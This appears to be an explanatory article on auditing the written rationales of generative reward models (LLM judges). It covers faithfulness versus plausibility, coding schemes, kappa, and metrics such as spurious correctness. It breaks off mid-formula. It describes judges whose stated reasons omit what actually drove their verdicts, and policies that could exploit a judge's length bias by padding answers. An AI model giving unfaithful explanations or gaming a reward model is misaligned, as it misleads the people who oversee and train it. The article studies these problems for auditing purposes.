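# Interpreting the written reasoning of generative reward models

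## What is a generative reward model, and what does it write?

A generative reward model is a language model that reads a request and two candidate responses, writes a comparison of them in ordinary language, and names the better one. Developers use these choices to train and evaluate other language models. The comparison may not explain why the model chose as it did, because a model can write a good argument for a choice it made for other reasons, but many researchers have treated it as an explanation.

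### Preference models and bare scores

A company that trains a chat assistant wants responses that people like, but it has no formula for that, so it collects preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a human annotator preferred. A preference model, also called a reward model, learns from many such pairs to predict the label on new ones, and is then used in place of the annotator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, the assistant under training (the policy) writes responses and the preference model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2024), a benchmark of reward models, also tests a simpler use, in which a developer samples several responses and keeps the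 one that the reward model ranks highest.

The conventional kind of preference model is the scalar reward model. It is a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, in which the probability that someone prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores. If y⁺ is the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one, the loss for that pair is

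loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the preferred response scores 3 points higher, σ ≈ 0.95 and the loss is about 0.05. If it scores only 0.1 higher, σ ≈ 0.52 and the loss is about 0.64, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the loss, so a score of 4.8 has no meaning by itself.

A scalar reward model's score also comes without a reason. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One response gets the order right, and the other is a full sentence that wrongly puts 9.11 first. The scalar model outputs only two scores, 4.8 and 4.7, which could come from a model that compares decimals correctly or from one that favours short answers. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar concern about length,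 noting that a model will probably learn to favour long answers if most of the preferred answers in its dataset are long.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that, as training proceeds, the policy's responses look less and less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A developer who knows which features drive the scores can guess where the extrapolation will go wrong.

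### From prompt to verdict

A generative reward model writes text instead of outputting only a number. Researchers often call it a judge, a term they also use for a general-purpose model prompted to do the same job without special training. The usual prompt is based on one from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It contains the user's question and two responses, labelled A and B. It lists factors to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and instructs the judge to ignore the responses' order and length. The judge is asked to compare the responses in a short explanation, then give its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

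The judge then writes its reasoning one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes two such texts for one pair of responses. The user had asked for the names of two ocean animal species. Response A was "Dolphin and shark", and response B listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge went through the factors one by one, found B more detailed under several of them, and chose B. A judge trained on preference data also found A less detailed, but it chose A because the user had asked for two species and B named three. Both texts read smoothly and lead to the letter they end with.

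Next, a program extracts the verdict and normally ignores the rest. One common method parses the finished text. Another generates no text and checks only which letter the model gives the higher probability as its first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared the two on five open-weight judges of 8 billion parameters or fewer and found that they can disagree. On 924 pairs where a judge would not have opened with a letter, the first-token verdict reversed 89.7% of the time when the two responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% for the parsed verdict. Judges that did open with a letter reached the other letter after reasoning on 0 to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. An auditor who receives a table of verdicts and a file of explanations should therefore ask how the verdicts were extracted, since some explanations may support the response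 that the table marks as the loser.

Many systems run the judge several times on the same pair and take a vote. Mahan and colleagues sampled 32 texts per pair, which raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points over a single sample. Voting makes the reasons for the final verdict harder to interpret, because some of the texts may favor the losing response, and the others may give different reasons for preferring the winner.

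When the verdicts serve as reward, the last step converts them into numbers. In *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, the judge compares them in pairs, and each response earns an advantage based on how it did against the others. If the judge only names a winner, each comparison counts as plus or minus one, divided by the length of the reasoning text, on the theory that longer reasoning means a closer call. In that version, the length of the text directly affects the policy's reward, but its content can affect the reward only through the verdict.

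Writing out the reasoning seems to change verdicts. With an untrained Llama 3.1 8B as judge, Mahan and colleagues measured 52.25% accuracy on a held-out set of preference pairs when the model gave only a letter, and 67.75% when it reasoned first and its answer was chosen by a vote over 32 samples. Voting accounts for some of that gain, but probably not most of it, judging by how much voting helped their trained judges.

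### The kinds of text an auditor may receive

"The judge's reasoning" can refer to several documents. The fullest is the raw thinking trace, the long text that a reasoning model produces before it answers, which can include false starts. Hong and colleagues trained a judge whose traces can run to thousands of tokens, where earlier judges wrote a few hundred. In one of their excerpts, the judge compares two recipes for *tahu gejrot*, an Indonesian tofu dish. It first favours B because B's recipe is complete, then checks the sauce, notes that the dish calls for a sweet soy sauce that only A includes, and shifts towards A.

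Raw traces are available mainly from models whose weights are public. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss can return its raw trace, but its hosted models do not, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users of the hosted models o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic documents that Claude's visible thinking text is a summary, never the raw trace, and that many models omit even the summary by default. Anthropic's earlier page *extended thinking*, from the period of the Claude 4 models, adds that a different model writes the summary and that the thinking model does not see it. If a summary doesn't mention the length of a response, for example, an auditor cannot tell whether the judge's trace omitted it or the summariser left it out.

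The other kind of document is the rationale, a shorter explanation that the judge delivers along with its verdict. Some prompts, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues, require the rationale before the verdict. Ye and colleagues had their judge fill in a small form with a field for the rationale followed by one for the better answer. Other prompts put the verdict first. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reproduces and criticises an influential early template that required two scores on the first line and an explanation below. One of the prompts in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) still requires the verdict before the explanation, and another requires the judge to leave the explanation blank.

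### What the order of text and verdict implies

A language model generates each token from the tokens before it, so a rationale written after a verdict cannot have caused that verdict. Wang and colleagues objected to the scores-first template for this reason. They moved the explanation to the front and compared both versions with the majority view of three human annotators on 80 questions. Agreement rose from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT, though these models are old and the test was small. A later comparison, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), found that judges generally did worse on easier material when they were not allowed to explain their verdicts. On harder material, weak judges often did much worse without explanations, while a few of the best did about as well or slightly better.

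A rationale written after the verdict can't be one of its causes, but it may still describe those causes correctly, just as a person can accurately explain a decision they have already made.

The reverse inference fails too. Text that comes before the verdict could have caused it and need not have. Ye and colleagues write the probability of a verdict as a sum over possible rationales:

P(verdict | prompt) = Σ P(verdict | rationale, prompt) × P(rationale | prompt).

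The prompt appears in both factors. When the judge generates its verdict letter, it conditions on the two responses as well as its own rationale, and nothing in the design forces it to base the verdict on the rationale. It could choose B because of some other feature of the responses and still write a rationale about accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) provides early evidence suggesting the same on a different task. It had ChatGPT classify the sentiment of short texts and mark which words mattered, sometimes before giving the label and sometimes after, and found that neither order gave clearly more faithful explanations.

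The order in which the rationale and verdict appear is even less informative when the judge is a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that models such as GPT-5.5 generate internal reasoning tokens before the visible response. If a prompt asks such a judge to explain first, the rationale comes before the printed letter but after a hidden trace in which the judge may have already reached its verdict.

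It is also easy to get a model to argue for a given conclusion, and several training methods depend on this. Ye and colleagues give the model a hint about which answer is better, once correct and once wrong, and have it write a judgment to match each hint. Huang and colleagues train a separate critic model to produce a thinking trace for a given verdict. As in other judgments, the explanation in these texts comes before the verdict, even though the model was given the verdict first.

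### The claim that written reasons make a judge interpretable

Zheng and colleagues listed explainability in 2023 as one of the two main benefits of using language models as judges, since the explanations make the outputs "interpretable". Ye and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2024, writing that their training method "ensures natural interpretability due to the generated rationales together with the judgments". They argued that people can spot the judge's errors by reading its explanations. Interpretability became a standard selling point. Hong and colleagues repeat the claim in 2025, and Huang and colleagues criticize scalar models for lacking what a written trace provides.

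Both of the original papers contain evidence against a strong reading of the claim. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 comparing two answers about business etiquette in Japan. When answer A came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed and wide-ranging, citing its advice on dress and language. When answer B came first, GPT-4 preferred B, again as more detailed and wide-ranging, this time citing forms of address and eye contact. The order of the answers changed the verdict, but neither explanation mentions it. The details each one cites are accurate, and someone who saw only one explanation would have had no reason to be suspicious.

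GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs in that study, which deliberately used very similar answers. The strongest current judges are much more consistent. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges that think before answering changed their verdicts after a swap on 1.4 to 2.6% of pairs from JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.6 with its reasoning switched off. The two tests use different material, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but position is clearly a smaller problem than it was. Interpreting the written reasoning is still difficult, because any other feature could also change a verdict without being mentioned in the text.

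Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade their judge's rationales at five stages of training. As the judge became more accurate, its rationales became more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one case, the judge compared two answers to an arithmetic problem, 700 metres and 475 metres, and correctly chose 475. But in its rationale it described the wrong answer as accurate and the right one as slightly simplified, and it missed the miscalculation in the wrong answer. Ye and colleagues conceded that a correct judgment may not be based on a correct rationale.

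### Plausible, sound, verdict-supporting, faithful

These cases involve different failures, and "interpretable" covers all of them. Four narrower words keep them apart.

A rationale is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, whether or not it accurately describes how the judge decided. It is *sound* if its claims about the two responses are true and relevant to their quality. It is *verdict-supporting* if its reasons favour the response the judge chose. It is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the verdict. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) drew part of this distinction before such judges were common, by separating whether an explanation fits the model's prediction from whether the input supports it. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) concluded that we should not assume that a language model's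 explanations of itself are faithful.

An invented comparison shows how the four come apart. A user asks, "What year did the Berlin Wall fall? Just the year, please." Response A gives 1989 and adds four sentences of history. Response B is "1991". The judge chooses A, which is reasonable, since 1989 is right. Now suppose that someone reruns the judge on altered responses. Changing the year in A to 1987 leaves the verdict at A. Padding B until it is twice as long as A, with 1991 still in it, moves the verdict to B. The judge was choosing the longer response. Here are four rationales it might have written for its original verdict:

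| Rationale for choosing A | Plausible | Sound | Verdict-supporting | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A gives the correct year and B does not." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "A is longer than B, and the longer answer is better." | To few readers | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A cites an official source for its date." | Until someone checks | No | Yes | No |
| "B obeys the request for just the year; A does not." | Not as a reason for A | Yes | No | No |

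Most readers would want the rationale about the correct year, which is sound but unfaithful. A person grading the judge's explanations would give it full marks without learning that the judge prefers longer answers, a preference that a policy in training could exploit by padding its answers. The rationale about length is faithful but unsound, because A is longer but length is no merit when the user wanted only a year. This rationale would get a poor grade, even though it is the only one of the four that would lead a developer to the fault. A faithful rationale can also be unsound because of a simple error, as when a judge treats 9.11 as larger than 9.9, writes that down, and chooses accordingly.

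The four properties also require different evidence. Readers' reactions show whether a rationale is plausible. To check whether it is sound, someone must compare it with the two responses and know the subject well enough to catch false claims. To check whether it supports the verdict, they need only the rationale and the verdict. Checking whether it is faithful requires evidence of how the judge reached its choice. In the Berlin example, getting that evidence took two altered responses and two more runs of the judge.

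## What can a careful reader find in the text?

A reader who has the request, the two responses and the judge's rationale can check whether the rationale is sound and whether it supports the verdict, without running the judge again.

### The same verdict with different reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two judges, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini, on a request for advertisements. The user wanted "powerful ads" for a product called Tips, on the theme of playing your game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Response A gave four slogans with hashtags, which mentioned playing ahead of time but never named the product. Response B gave three slogans under a heading that included "Under 100 Characters". All three named Tips, but none mentioned playing in advance. The human experts and both judges preferred B.

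o3-mini and o3 gave mostly different reasons. o3-mini wrote that B presents its ads as under 100 characters while A doesn't mention the count, that B's emoji add appeal, and that B labels each option clearly. o3 wrote that A exceeds the limit and never names the product, while B keeps to the limit. It added that B leaves out "play in advance" but does better on length and name.

A reader can check all of this. With hashtags included, three of A's four slogans are over 100 characters and the other is 90, so o3 was right about the limit, though it overgeneralized slightly. (The user didn't say whether the limit was in characters or words, and both responses fit if it was in words.) o3-mini's points about the heading and the labels are also true, but a heading about short ads is no evidence that the ads are short, and nothing in o3-mini's list suggests that it counted. *Debate Helps Weak Judges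 Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorts judges' reasoning into several modes, and o3-mini's fits the one called a "shortcut", in which the verdict relies on the material without independent work, for example by restating a debater's claim as if that verified it. Of the two sets of reasons, only o3's would have led a judge to notice if B's heading had been false.

The lists don't establish the further claim by Wang, Liu and colleagues that o3-mini relied on superficial cues. Both o3-mini and o3 are reasoning models, and the lists are only their rationales, not their thinking traces. o3-mini could have counted the characters and then listed other reasons, and o3 could have chosen B for its tidy layout.

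### False claims and petty ones

o3-mini's reasons were mostly true but weak. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give an example of a false one. A user asked for the main causes of the French Revolution. Response A listed economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war. Response B put it down mainly to Louis XVI being a weak leader. The judge chose A, which was the better answer, but it wrote that both responses were factually correct and that A was better structured. The human critique says that B is inaccurate, particularly in blaming the king's weakness. It takes some knowledge of history to see this, and a reader without it would probably accept the judge's sentence.

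In the paper's other example, the judge gives a petty reason. The request was for a comforting message to a friend who had lost his job. Response A expressed sympathy and offered to meet for coffee. Response B told the friend that everything happens for a reason and not to stress too much. The judge chose B for its upbeat energy and criticized A's "I'm so sorry to hear" as a little sombre. The remark about tone is defensible, but it concerns a single phrase, and the judge missed the main fault in the human critique, which is that B brushes aside the friend's feelings. The paper presents this as a correct verdict with a weak critique, but the verdict was probably wrong too, since the human critique faults the response the judge chose.

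Specific reasons can be false too. In another case from Wang, Liu and colleagues, a user wanted to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports, and each response proposed a different command-line option. One of the trained judges praised response A for using the actual option, but according to the human annotators, that option was incorrect or didn't exist. The judge's claim would look convincing to anyone who didn't check the tool's documentation.

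### Coding the reasons

To get beyond anecdotes, a reader can sort individual reasons into the three types used by Wang, Liu and colleagues. An evidence-grounded reason cites something concrete in a response, such as the exact location of an error. A criterion-grounded reason names a relevant standard without locating the problem, as in "the code has a logical error". A generic or style reason is broader still, as in "Response B is more detailed".

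They also define seven tags for flaws. The illustrations below are invented, and each could come from a rationale for choosing B in the advertising example.

| Flaw tag | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | Concerns format, length or tone, not content | "B uses emoji and clear labels; A is plain." |
| Generic correctness | Calls one response more correct without evidence | "B is more accurate than A." |
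| Generic relevance | Calls one response more relevant without pointing to content | "B is closer than A to what the user wanted." |
| One-sided praise | Praises one response without comparing it with the other | "B opens with a question about stress." |
| Unfalsifiable | Nobody could confirm or refute it from the responses | "B would win more customers." |
| Non sequitur | The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises | "B names the product, so it meets the length limit." |
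| Contradiction | Conflicts with another statement in the same rationale | "Only B meets the limit", after "Both meet the limit". |

The example of one-sided praise shows why a comparison matters. B does open with a question about stress, but so does A. A single reason can also get more than one tag. For example, "B has lively emoji" would count as both "style only" and "one-sided praise".

The scheme needs some adapting before an auditor uses it. It treats remarks about style as flaws, but whether style is a fair reason depends on the request. One of the human experts' reasons for preferring B was that hashtags don't belong in ads. The scheme also has no tags for a plainly false claim or for missing the main issue, the faults in the French Revolution and job-loss examples, so an auditor should add both. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a strict yes-or-no rule for cases where the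 auditor already knows what is wrong with the losing response. The rationale passes if it identifies that specific error, and fails if it only calls the other answer better or more accurate or points to a different error.

### How a fluent rationale sways its reader

A rationale can change what the reader thinks of the responses, which makes the rationale harder to assess fairly. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. The raters saw each answer with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. Compared with earlier ratings of the same answers alone, an argument in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, and an argument against lowered those of right answers by more than a point. The arguments held no new evidence,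 and the questions needed only everyday knowledge. Arguments in favour also lowered the ratings of right answers, perhaps because arguing for something obvious seems suspicious.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that most participants couldn't solve. They gave 125 high-school graduates answers to hard science and mathematics questions, half of them wrong, and asked which were correct. The results imply the following rates of acceptance:

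| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people regardless of whether the answer is correct. But most of the increase in acceptance was for correct answers, and with 25 people in each group, the increase for wrong answers could be due to chance. Still, only the arguments for and against noticeably reduced acceptance of wrong answers.

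Some faults are much easier to see than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues planted errors in explanations of moral judgments and showed 800 people one explanation each. Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those missing a necessary step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40%, and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report one. Length seems to matter less. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI's recommendation slightly more often when they saw its reasoning, and brief and extensive versions had about the same effect.

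These experiments used explanations of single answers or recommendations, so the effects may differ in size for an auditor comparing two responses. They still give an auditor reason to read the responses first and write down a preference and the main differences before seeing the rationale or the verdict. A written record of the preference is useful because the annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) failed to notice when the experimenters swapped their stated preferences. The list of differences makes it easier to spot what the rationale omits.

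### Sampling, quoting and agreement

To estimate how common a fault is, the auditor needs a random sample of rationales, not a few striking examples. If 20 out of 100 randomly chosen rationales contain a false claim, the rate for the whole set is probably between 13% and 29%. If none of 60 do, the true rate could still be about 5%. When a judge is 90% accurate, a random sample of 100 rationales will include only about ten wrong verdicts, so it helps to draw a second sample from the wrong verdicts alone. The auditor should report the second sample's figures separately, because flaws may be much more common there than in the judge's work as a whole.

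The auditor should fix the codes before the main reading, or the definitions will drift as new cases turn up. A pilot helps find missing codes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) studied the reasons that people and models gave when deciding whether images were real or synthetic. It began with ten categories and added three after a pilot of 200 reasons. One of them covers stock replies that report no visible signs of AI but cite nothing in the image. The study also recorded whether each reason named a detail that someone could check. Both methods also apply to judges, which often use stock phrases about clarity and detail.

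For every code, the reader should copy out the words that justify it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this for judges' rationales about literary style, recording which criteria a rationale used, whether each counted for or against the passage, and the phrases that showed it. For the code "false claim", the reader should also quote the part of the response that proves the claim wrong. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) followed a similar rule when checking a model's labels for text passages. The human rater judged each label from the passage alone, and used the model's rationale only to find the relevant lines and classify the mistake. The paper warns that the model's framing could still have influenced the rater.

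Two people should then code the same rationales independently. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of errors in legal reasoning, two raters applied nine error types to each of 480 outputs and settled their disagreements in a group session. Raw agreement between readers can mislead, since two people who almost never use a code will agree most of the time by default. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

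κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the proportion of cases on which the readers agree and P_e is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each reader uses the code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two readers check 100 rationales for contradictions. Each finds four, but only two are the same. They agree on 96 of the 100, so P_o = 0.96. Chance agreement is P_e = 0.04² + 0.96² ≈ 0.923, which gives a kappa of about 0.48. If each had found contradictions in half of the rationales and they had agreed on 96, kappa would be 0.92. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports a more extreme case, in which some model judges had kappas near or below zero against human annotators despite high raw agreement, because violations were rare. For rare flaws, an auditor should report the counts next to kappa.

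Fine distinctions also lower agreement. The human annotators in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether an answer was correct but only 0.41 on which of 13 error types applied, mostly because the guidelines left room for interpretation. The legal study reached 0.72 with nine types refined with experts. If readers can't reliably tell generic correctness from generic relevance, merging the two is better than reporting a precise rate for each.

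An auditor with thousands of rationales will want a model to read some of them. Models seem to handle broad questions badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues asked three models, all now old, whether each of 49 critiques was correct. The models were right on 27%, 49% and 73% of them, and did better when they could compare the critique with a human one. The judges in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) read explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings hardly separated explanations that would help the requester from those that wouldn't. One judge separated them almost perfectly when asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) also found that ordinary plausible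 explanations shifted models' judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did. It is sensible to ask the model narrow questions, such as "Does response A name the product?", and have people check a random sample of its answers.

### Do the reasons support the verdict?

To test whether a rationale supports its verdict, a reader can hide the verdict, read the rationale, and predict which response won. The rationale fails the test if the prediction is wrong or the reader can't make one.

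*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* automates the check for judges that decide whether a response meets a given criterion. A separate model reads the response, criterion, critique and verdict, and decides whether the critique supports the verdict. In seven of eight settings, it found support more often when the judge wrote its critique after the verdict than before it. A judge that writes its critique second can fit it to the verdict it has already given, so such support is weak evidence that the stated reasons influenced the verdict.

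Support can also be partial. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, ask whether the verdict would survive everything that the rationale leaves open. They give each criterion k a weight ω_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and a comparison value d_k between −1 (B is much better) and +1 (A is much better). The parts of the rationale that pass verification narrow each d_k to a range. With v = +1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B, the support is the worst case over all values still allowed:

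support = min ( v × Σ ω_k d_k ).

If this is positive, the stated reasons are enough for the verdict.

Suppose a rationale chooses B because it follows the instructions better. Following instructions has a weight of 0.6, and the rationale narrows d on that criterion to between −1 and −0.5. Persuasiveness has a weight of 0.4, but the rationale doesn't mention it, so d there could be anything from −1 to +1. In the worst case for B, the support is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, which means A could be so much more persuasive that it deserves to win. If the rationale had established that the two were equally persuasive, the support would be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the verdict would hold. Few human readers will calculate this, but it is useful for them to distinguish a criterion the rationale omits from one on which it finds a tie. The result also depends on the weights, which the auditor chooses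 and which may differ from the judge's.

Sun and colleagues score soundness and coverage separately. For soundness, a conclusion is only as reliable as the weakest claim it rests on. For coverage, a model lists the important differences between the responses without seeing the rationale, and the score depends on how many of them the rationale addresses with supported claims. A rationale can score well on one and badly on the other. The job-loss critique, for example, supports its verdict and contains no plainly false claims, but its coverage is poor.

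### From a fault in the text to its cause

A reader can show that a rationale makes a false claim about a response by quoting the claim and the passage it misdescribes, without knowing what happened inside the judge. The reader can also show from the text alone that a rationale contradicts itself or gives reasons that favour the losing response. These findings are enough to mark a rationale as unsound, or to stop showing it to users as an explanation.

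Any claim about what caused the verdict is only a hypothesis at this stage. The advertising example might suggest that o3-mini favours responses that announce their own compliance. Reading more of its rationales would show how often it gives that kind of reason, but testing whether such announcements change its verdicts would require removing them and running the judge again.

Counting words in rationales can't show what affected a verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) searched judges' rationales for words about sources and citations, and treated the results only as supporting evidence. A judge may mention a citation that didn't affect its verdict. Conversely, in *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels about a response's date or author shifted verdicts, but the explanations didn't mention them.

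Reading rationales in pairs can produce better hypotheses. Haverals and Martin showed judges the same literary passages with different author labels, and the judges praised a feature under one label but faulted it under the other. A reader with only one rationale from each pair would have missed the reversal.

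## Are correct verdicts reached for good reasons?

A person can read a few hundred rationales, but not enough to compare dozens of judges on thousands of pairs. In 2026 several research groups automated much of the reading. Most compared a judge's reasons with reference reasons for the same pair, written by people or by a stronger model, and counted how often a correct verdict came with reasons that didn't match. By these measures, judges with almost the same accuracy differ widely in the quality of their reasons. The exact rates are much less certain, because they depend on who wrote the reference reasons and which model graded the match.

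### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues' measure, Rationale Consistency, uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators chose between two responses and wrote down why. The researchers used GPT-5 to split the annotators' comments on each pair into atomic reasons, which each make a single claim, and to remove vague remarks and repetitions. The test set has 1,000 pairs, divided equally among code, science, general conversation and multilingual tasks, with three to seven human reasons per pair.

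The judge under test lists its reasons, most important first, and then gives a verdict. In a procedure called MetaJudge, another model compares this list with a list of human reasons and scores how fully each of the judge's reasons makes the same point as a human one. A full match scores 1. A reason scores 0 if it contradicts the human one or names a general weakness without locating it.

Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so that a judge can't get credit for several points by writing one broad sentence. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy is cooking for four, and annotators prefer recipe B to recipe A. The table gives invented match scores for a judge's three reasons.

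| Human reason | "A ignores the allergy and the number of guests" | "A never says how hot the oven should be" | "B is friendlier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contains peanuts | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A makes only two portions | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| A gives no oven temperature | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The sentence about the allergy and the guests fits two human reasons but can count only once, so the best total is 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. Dividing by the three human reasons gives 0.58. Rationale Consistency is the mean of these fractions over N pairs:

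RC = (1/N) Σ ( Sₖ / Hₖ ),

where Hₖ is the number of human reasons for pair k, and Sₖ is the highest total that any one-to-one matching can reach. This is a form of recall, the share of the human reasons that the judge found. The remark about friendliness earns nothing, but it doesn't lower the score either.

In the advertising example, o3's reasoning included three of the annotators' four reasons, and o3-mini's included none. In another example, both responses continued a story about *Naruto* characters visiting a strange planet. Annotators disliked response A because it gave a dragon the name of a character already in the story, strayed from the team's exploration, and barely described the planet. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a version of DeepSeek-R1 both chose B. Gemini's reasoning mentioned the dragon without explaining the problem, which scored 0.25, and its other remarks, such as "better plot",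 added nothing, so its total was 0.25 out of 3, or 8.3%. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included all three points and scored 100%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best had a consistency of only around 0.4. More accurate judges generally had higher consistency, but o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's even though the two were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also had much lower consistency than Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. The ranking of models stayed mostly the same on 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first.

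A score of 0.4 means that the judge missed, or only partly made, many of the points that annotators made. All of the judge's own reasons could still be sound, so the score doesn't mean that 60% of them are bad.

### Spurious correctness and fidelity

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced partial credit with a pass or a fail. A grader model picks out the decisive factors in the reference reasons, such as a factual error or a missed instruction, then checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them. A rationale fails if it cites the wrong factor or only calls the winning response more detailed.

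Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason. In their example, a user froze during a presentation. Response A offers sympathy and three tips for recovering, and response B explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers A, but its reason is that A's bulleted list is easier to scan, whereas the reason given in the reference is that A is kind and B is clinical.

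Suppose a judge gets C verdicts right out of N, and U of those correct verdicts come with a rationale that fails. Then

accuracy = C / N,

spurious correctness = U / C,

fidelity = (C − U) / N.

Fidelity is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the rationale is acceptable. It equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness), where spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails. RRM-32B, an open-weight generative reward model, had 74.7% accuracy and 59.0% spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, so its fidelity was 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%.

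These are some of the HelpSteer3 results from Lai and colleagues, for models that all date from 2025:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
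| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Across the full set of judges, accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 72.5% to 79.9%, while spurious correctness ranged from 5.6% to 59.0%. A developer comparing judges only by accuracy would see almost no difference between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, although the grader rejected more than three times as many of gpt-oss-120b's rationales.

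Stronger models had lower rates of spurious correctness, and most models had lower rates when they thought before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 15.7% to 12.5% with thinking, and GPT-5's from 20.5% to 11.7%. Lai and colleagues present this as a general trend, but DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose with thinking on all three of their benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, it rose from 24.9% to 29.5%, while the model's accuracy rose slightly.

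### Lucky verdicts

Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the judge having only two options. They first looked at MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that models almost never reached a correct answer through an invalid solution. A mathematics problem usually has a huge number of possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom produces the right one, whereas a judge could pick the better of two responses half the time by guessing. Developers who train models on mathematics face the same difficulty with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which they often remove or rewrite so that the model has to supply the answer.

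On HelpSteer3 pairs, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. The rate was 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge from the RM-R1 family. (The paper's own summary gives 20–30%, which is lower than two of these three figures.)

A simple model shows how much of this luck could explain. Imagine a judge that either finds the real difference between two responses or tosses a coin. Its tosses go wrong about as often as they go right, so it has about as many lucky verdicts as errors. If its accuracy is a, the lucky share of its correct verdicts is

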